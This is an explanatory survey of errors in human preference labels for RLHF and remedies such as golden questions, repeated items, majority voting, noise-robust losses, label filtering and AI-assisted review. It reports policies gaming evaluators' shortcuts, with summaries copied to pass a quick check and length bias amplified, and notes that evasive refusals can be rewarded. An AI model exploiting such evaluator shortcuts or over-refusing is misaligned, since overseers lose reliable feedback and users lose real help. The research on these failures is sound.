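Training a policy against a reward model amplifies the reward model's systematic errors. In the ideal case, training with a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the starting policy multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(gap/λ), where the gap is the difference between their scores. In the last row of the table, the reward model scores the longer of two equally good responses 0.49 higher. With λ = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by about 2.7. With λ = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 130. Real training stops short of this ideal, but it shifts the odds in the same direction.

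*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) may describe an early case of this. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-2 on 60,000 human comparisons to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Evaluators chose the best of four summaries, and the researchers kept collecting labels as the model changed. The model ended up copying whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Evaluators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 96% of the Reddit comparisons and 84% of the news comparisons.

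Copying helped keep the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the trained model and found 26 and 29 of them accurate, compared with 6 of 30 for the untrained model on each task. They had told evaluators to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, so a careful evaluator could have had good reason to reward copied sentences.

Ziegler and colleagues doubted that this was the whole explanation, because it didn't account for the strong preference for the policy's summaries over human-written ones. They suggested that some evaluators were mainly checking whether a summary was copied, which is much faster than checking whether it is accurate and covers the main points. If so, the policy learned to produce summaries that pass the quick check. They admit that they failed to detect the evaluators' shortcut, partly because collecting labels during training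 made quality control harder. They didn't observe how evaluators worked, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

The experiment also illustrates why a policy can exploit a shortcut without anyone noticing. The same pool of evaluators supplied the training labels and judged the final summaries. If they used the same quick check both times, the policy would look better the more it exploited the check. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this problem and published sample summaries so that readers could judge the quality.

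Casper and colleagues cite evasive answers as an example of correlated mistakes, and such answers could spread in a similar way. An evaluator can approve a vague refusal at a glance, while a detailed answer takes time to check. If many evaluators take this shortcut, the policy learns to say little. However, evaluators can also prefer evasive answers because their instructions put harmlessness above all else, in which case even careful evaluators would choose them.

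### Strain shared by many evaluators

Working conditions could also produce a correlated error. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that evaluators under prolonged strain, for example from reading distressing material, start to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. A policy trained on their labels would then validate distressed users more and take longer to direct them to practical help.

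In their worked example, evaluators give 20% of labels under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. This raises the overall preference for validation from 50% to 53%, which gives it a score advantage of about 0.12. Averaging the labels does not remove this shift, even if the evaluators work independently, because it always goes in the same direction. Shared conditions also make labels partly redundant. With evaluators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 evaluators provide only as much information as about 48 independent evaluators.

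These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested the hypothesis. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from comparing chatbot responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that evaluators prefer validation more strongly the more distressing content they see, but testing this would require companies' internal records. Outsiders could check whether models are unusually validating on prompts about distress but not on neutral ones. That pattern could also have other causes, such as a company deliberately training its model to be comforting.

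## What reduces the mistakes or their effects?

Developers can discourage careless labels, outvote them by collecting several labels for each comparison, or limit their influence during training. Most of these remedies work best against random guessing. Consistent shortcuts, such as always picking the longer response, are harder to detect and correct for.

### Checking and paying evaluators

A golden question is an item with a known answer that the developer mixes in with ordinary items. Liu and colleagues study a contract that gives every evaluator a base wage, plus a bonus if their answers to the golden questions suggest enough attention. The developer can't see how carefully someone reads, so the bonus has to make careful reading worth the effort.

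A strategic evaluator will do only enough to pass. Suppose the bonus requires 80% attention and an evaluator works at 95%. With many golden questions, this person would be almost certain to pass even at 90% or 85%, so their effort drifts down toward 80%. A developer who wants 95% attention therefore has to set the requirement close to 95%, where some people who work at that level will miss the bonus through bad luck. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of this shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of golden questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it only by a factor of about 2.4.

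Golden questions need clear-cut answers, because otherwise a careful evaluator with unusual taste could fail. They also need to look ordinary, or evaluators can recognize them and be careful only on those. Liu and colleagues find candidates by taking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. In most of the six datasets they examined, the reward model matched the recorded label on more than 90% of its most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest having experts screen the candidates and using between a few dozen and a hundred. Pairs chosen this way tend to be easy, so an evaluator who skims may pass and still get harder pairs wrong. If the reward model favors long responses, evaluators could also pass by simply choosing the longer response.

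The researchers tested this on 90 workers from Prolific, an online recruitment platform. Each worker picked the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were golden questions, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay for getting both right. For 45 workers, the golden questions looked like the others. The other 45 workers saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response. With ordinary-looking questions, workers who passed got 92.2% of the other seven pairs right, and those who failed got 81.1%. With the added instruction, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%.

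The ordinary-looking questions separated the two groups better, but the samples were small, and a gap of 11 percentage points is less than one question in seven. The experiment shows that golden questions help identify careless evaluators. It does not show that a bonus makes anyone more careful, because all 90 workers could earn it. Two questions are also easy to pass by luck. Someone who always guesses has a 25% chance of getting both right, and someone who pays attention 80% of the time has an 81% chance.

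A larger trial did compare people with and without a bonus, although on a different task. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them could earn £0.75 on top of their £1.95 by scoring in the top 10%. The offer didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because the bonus was too small or too hard to win, or because people were already doing their best on a difficult task. A bonus for everyone who passes might work better. Neither study tested hourly pay, longer time limits or breaks, which address the causes of carelessness more directly.

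Beck and colleagues found that participants rejected fewer figures when they also had to supply the correct figure for each one they rejected. A labeling tool that requires a written reason for only one of the possible answers could cause a similar systematic error. Requiring the same amount of work for every answer is an easy way to avoid this.

Many comparisons have no known answer and so can't serve as golden questions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose showing evaluators some items twice and checking whether they agree with themselves. Guesses match an earlier label half the time. If an evaluator pays attention with probability t, and attentive people contradict themselves on a share d/2 of repeated items, then:

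agreement = 1/2 + t·(1 − d)/2

With t = 0.8 and d = 0.1, the evaluator's two labels agree 86% of the time. The usual alternative to repeating items is to have an expert inspect a sample of each person's labels. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues analyzed, the expert would need to inspect 100 to 500 labels per evaluator, because most pairs were close calls. Repeating items often did better in their calculations, and it doesn't penalize evaluators for unusual taste.

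That advantage depends on attentive people rarely contradicting themselves. In the three-day retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were all fully attentive, d would be 0.64, and repeated items would be much less useful for measuring attention. The formula also requires the evaluator to be equally attentive on both occasions. If attention varies independently between them, t becomes t², and a developer using the formula would mistake 80% attention for 64%.

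Repeated items also fail to catch habits, because an evaluator who always picks the longer response, or always asks the same chatbot to choose, will look almost perfectly consistent.

### Several evaluators per item

Asking several people to label the same pair and taking the majority answer removes many independent errors. If each evaluator errs independently 20% of the time, the majority answer is wrong 10.4% of the time with three evaluators and 5.8% with five. The developer pays three or five times as much per pair, and could instead spend the extra money on labeling new pairs.

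Majority voting can't remove errors that all evaluators make. Suppose all evaluators misjudge the same 10% of items because they miss the same fault, and err independently 20% of the time on the rest. One evaluator is then wrong on 28% of items, a majority of three on 19.4% and a majority of five on 15.2%, and adding more evaluators can't bring the error rate below 10%.

Evaluators seem to share many of their errors. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked Prolific workers to check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time, and majority votes, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, were right 80.6% of the time. If the errors had been independent, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences are hard for everyone, so the shortfall may not come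 from shared carelessness.

Majority voting can erase legitimate minority views on matters of taste. If 60% of attentive people prefer response A, a single label favors A 60% of the time, but a majority vote of five favors A 68% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this nearly doubles the gap between the two responses' scores, from 0.41 to 0.77. With a hundred voters per pair, the data would show almost no preference for B, even though 40% of people prefer it. A developer can avoid this by keeping every individual label and training on the share of votes each response received. Since most disagreement between evaluators may reflect taste, majority votes suit factual checks better than preferences.

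### Correcting the loss or the labels

A developer can also make training less sensitive to wrong labels by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimize. Let P be the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded label, and ε the assumed share of flipped labels. Four versions of the loss are:

ordinary loss = −log P

random-response loss = −log(0.9·P + 0.05)

smoothed loss = −(1 − ε)·log P − ε·log(1 − P)

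robust loss = [−(1 − ε)·log P + ε·log(1 − P)] / (1 − 2ε)

The random-response loss is based on Christiano and colleagues' assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. The smoothed loss uses label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. The robust loss comes from the version of DPO that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues designed for noisy labels. It subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label, so that the average over correct and flipped labels equals the ordinary loss on correct labels.

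The table below uses ε = 5%, the error rate when 10% of answers are random. The middle columns show how strongly one wrong label narrows a correct score gap. The last column shows the gap that a model trained with each loss would learn from unlimited data on a pair where 90% of attentive people agree. The correct gap for that pair is 2.20.

| Loss | Wrong label's push at a gap of 1 | At a gap of 3 | At a gap of 5 | Learned gap |
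|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.82 |
| Random-response | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 2.20 |
| Smoothed | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.54 |
| Robust | 0.79 | 1.01 | 1.05 | 2.20 |

The random-response loss suits careless mistakes well because a label that contradicts a large gap has almost no effect on training. The robust loss reaches the same average by increasing the effect of every label, including the wrong ones, and relies on most labels being correct. Label smoothing keeps the model from becoming overconfident about individual labels, but it further shrinks a gap that random error has already reduced.

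These corrections require almost no extra computation, but they depend on a good estimate of the flip rate. If 5% of labels are flipped and the developer assumes 10%, the robust loss gives a gap of 2.94 instead of the correct 2.20. The corrections also rely on errors favoring neither response. In the earlier example, careless evaluators usually pick the longer response, and ordinary training produces a gap of +0.20 in its favor when the correct gap is −0.41. If the developer treats the 30% of careless labels as coin flips, the robust loss raises the gap to +0.29, further from the correct value.

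Another approach is to find suspicious labels and leave them out, as Gao and colleagues did by filtering out unclear pairs. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does this during training. It compares each labeled response with the reward model's predictions for other responses. A match is good if the texts are similar in meaning and the label fits the prediction. Optimal transport, a mathematical technique for matching two sets of points with the smallest total mismatch, then pairs up a fixed share of the data. The method leaves labels without a good match out of that training step, such as a bad rating for a response that closely resembles well-rated ones.

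Pan and colleagues tested the method by flipping 20% of the training labels in three datasets. On HelpSteer, the mean squared error of the reward model's predictions was 0.083 with ordinary training and 0.063 with the new method. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the error fell from 0.089 to 0.057. The best competing method came close, with errors of 0.066 and 0.062. Policies trained with the improved reward model also scored somewhat higher on three safety tests. The researchers note that the method needs more computing power and can fail when wrong labels form a consistent pattern, as they would if many evaluators took the same shortcut.

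To decide how much data to leave out, Pan and colleagues first estimated noise rates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong. It flagged 3.58% of the labels in HelpSteer, 38.97% in Anthropic's human preference dataset HH-RLHF, and 47.77% in SHP, another preference dataset. Random guessing probably doesn't explain the two high figures, since evaluators would have had to guess on about 78% of the items in HH-RLHF and 96% in SHP.

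A flag can also mark a disagreement over taste or a hard case that the program's underlying model gets wrong. The researchers' data preparation may also have added flags. They counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, about twice the 161,000 comparisons in its training set, which suggests that they labeled the two responses in each pair separately. A good response that lost to a better one would then be labeled negative, and a program could reasonably flag it even though the evaluator had chosen correctly.

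In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) flipped suspicious labels instead of dropping them. They trained a reward model on all the human labels in a dataset, then reversed every label the model contradicted. This changed 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in a dataset of Reddit summaries. They then used DPO to train one policy on the original labels and another on the revised labels. On HH-RLHF, the win rate against the model from before DPO training was 51.0% with the original labels and 55.7% with the revised ones. On the summaries, the win rates were 59.4% and 60.2%, a difference small enough to be due to chance with 4,000 test prompts.

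The HH-RLHF result suggests the flips did more good than harm. But the judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the flips may have helped partly by making the labels more uniform or closer to an AI's preferences. Flipping could also make the labels worse if most evaluators took the same shortcut, because the reward model would learn the shortcut and then flip the labels of the careful minority.

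### Help from AI

AI models can reduce the number of items that people judge. In RLTHF, a method from Xu and colleagues, GPT-4o labels every pair of responses and a reward model learns from those labels. The method then reverses the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, sends the next most doubtful pairs to people, and retrains the reward model on the human labels and the AI labels that look most reliable. After several rounds, people had labeled 6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, and the reward model's accuracy was 89.6%, compared with 74.7% for GPT-4o alone. The resulting policy had a win rate of 58.1%, versus 55.7% for one trained entirely on human labels.

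However, the "human" labels in this experiment came from the existing dataset, after the researchers had flipped a quarter of them to agree with a reward model. The results therefore don't show how well tired or hurried people would judge the selected pairs. Evaluators with fewer pairs to judge could spend more time on each, but the selected pairs are harder than average. By default, RLTHF counts each human label four times in training, so a careless label also does more damage.

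Jain and colleagues divided the work in a similar way, with real evaluators. Their AI fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences, more often than the evaluators' majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the evaluators. Using the evaluators' votes on those sentences and the AI's ratings on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

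AI models can also point out faults that an evaluator might miss. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained CriticGPT to write critiques of computer code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers written by ChatGPT to create training examples with known faults. CriticGPT caught many more of these bugs than experienced contractors did, even though the contractors spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. The researchers attribute the contractors' lower scores mainly to shorter reviews, followed by gaps in knowledge and the difficulty of the task. Of these causes, more care would probably help most with the shorter reviews.

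The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first evaluator had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again using the critique. In 24% of these cases, reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second evaluator gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison overstates the critic's benefit if the critic flagged answers that were worse to begin with, or if reviewers wrongly accepted its criticism of sound answers.

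CriticGPT sometimes invents bugs. Contractors who used it wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than the model's own. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether the improved labels lead to a better policy. They warn that critic models could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels, which might make RLHF less effective.

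The main objection to AI help is that evaluators may defer to the AI and repeat its errors. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labeled quotes with or without suggestions from a language model. When the suggestions were already highlighted, full agreement among five evaluators rose from 8% to 38%, and their majority labels moved toward the model's. A developer who measured quality by agreement would see a large improvement, even though five people who accept the same suggestion provide little more information than the model alone. In the trial by Beck and colleagues, participants with a favorable view of AI missed more of the wrong figures than skeptics did.

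When people defer to an AI, help becomes less useful where they most need to correct it. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested assistance on 122 items where an AI model had low confidence. One form of help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on items the AI had answered correctly. On items it had answered incorrectly, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. When people saw the model's outputs directly, they adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

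AI assistance can reduce mistakes, depending on what it shows evaluators. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of assistance and found that displaying the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence led evaluators to rely on the AI too much. Showing only search results and quoted evidence avoided this over-reliance and raised the accuracy of the combined system from 89.3% to 91.3%. This kind of help saves evaluators the work of searching but still requires them to read and decide. But as the evaluators improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping, and the forms of assistance that had encouraged over-reliance made their ratings worse.
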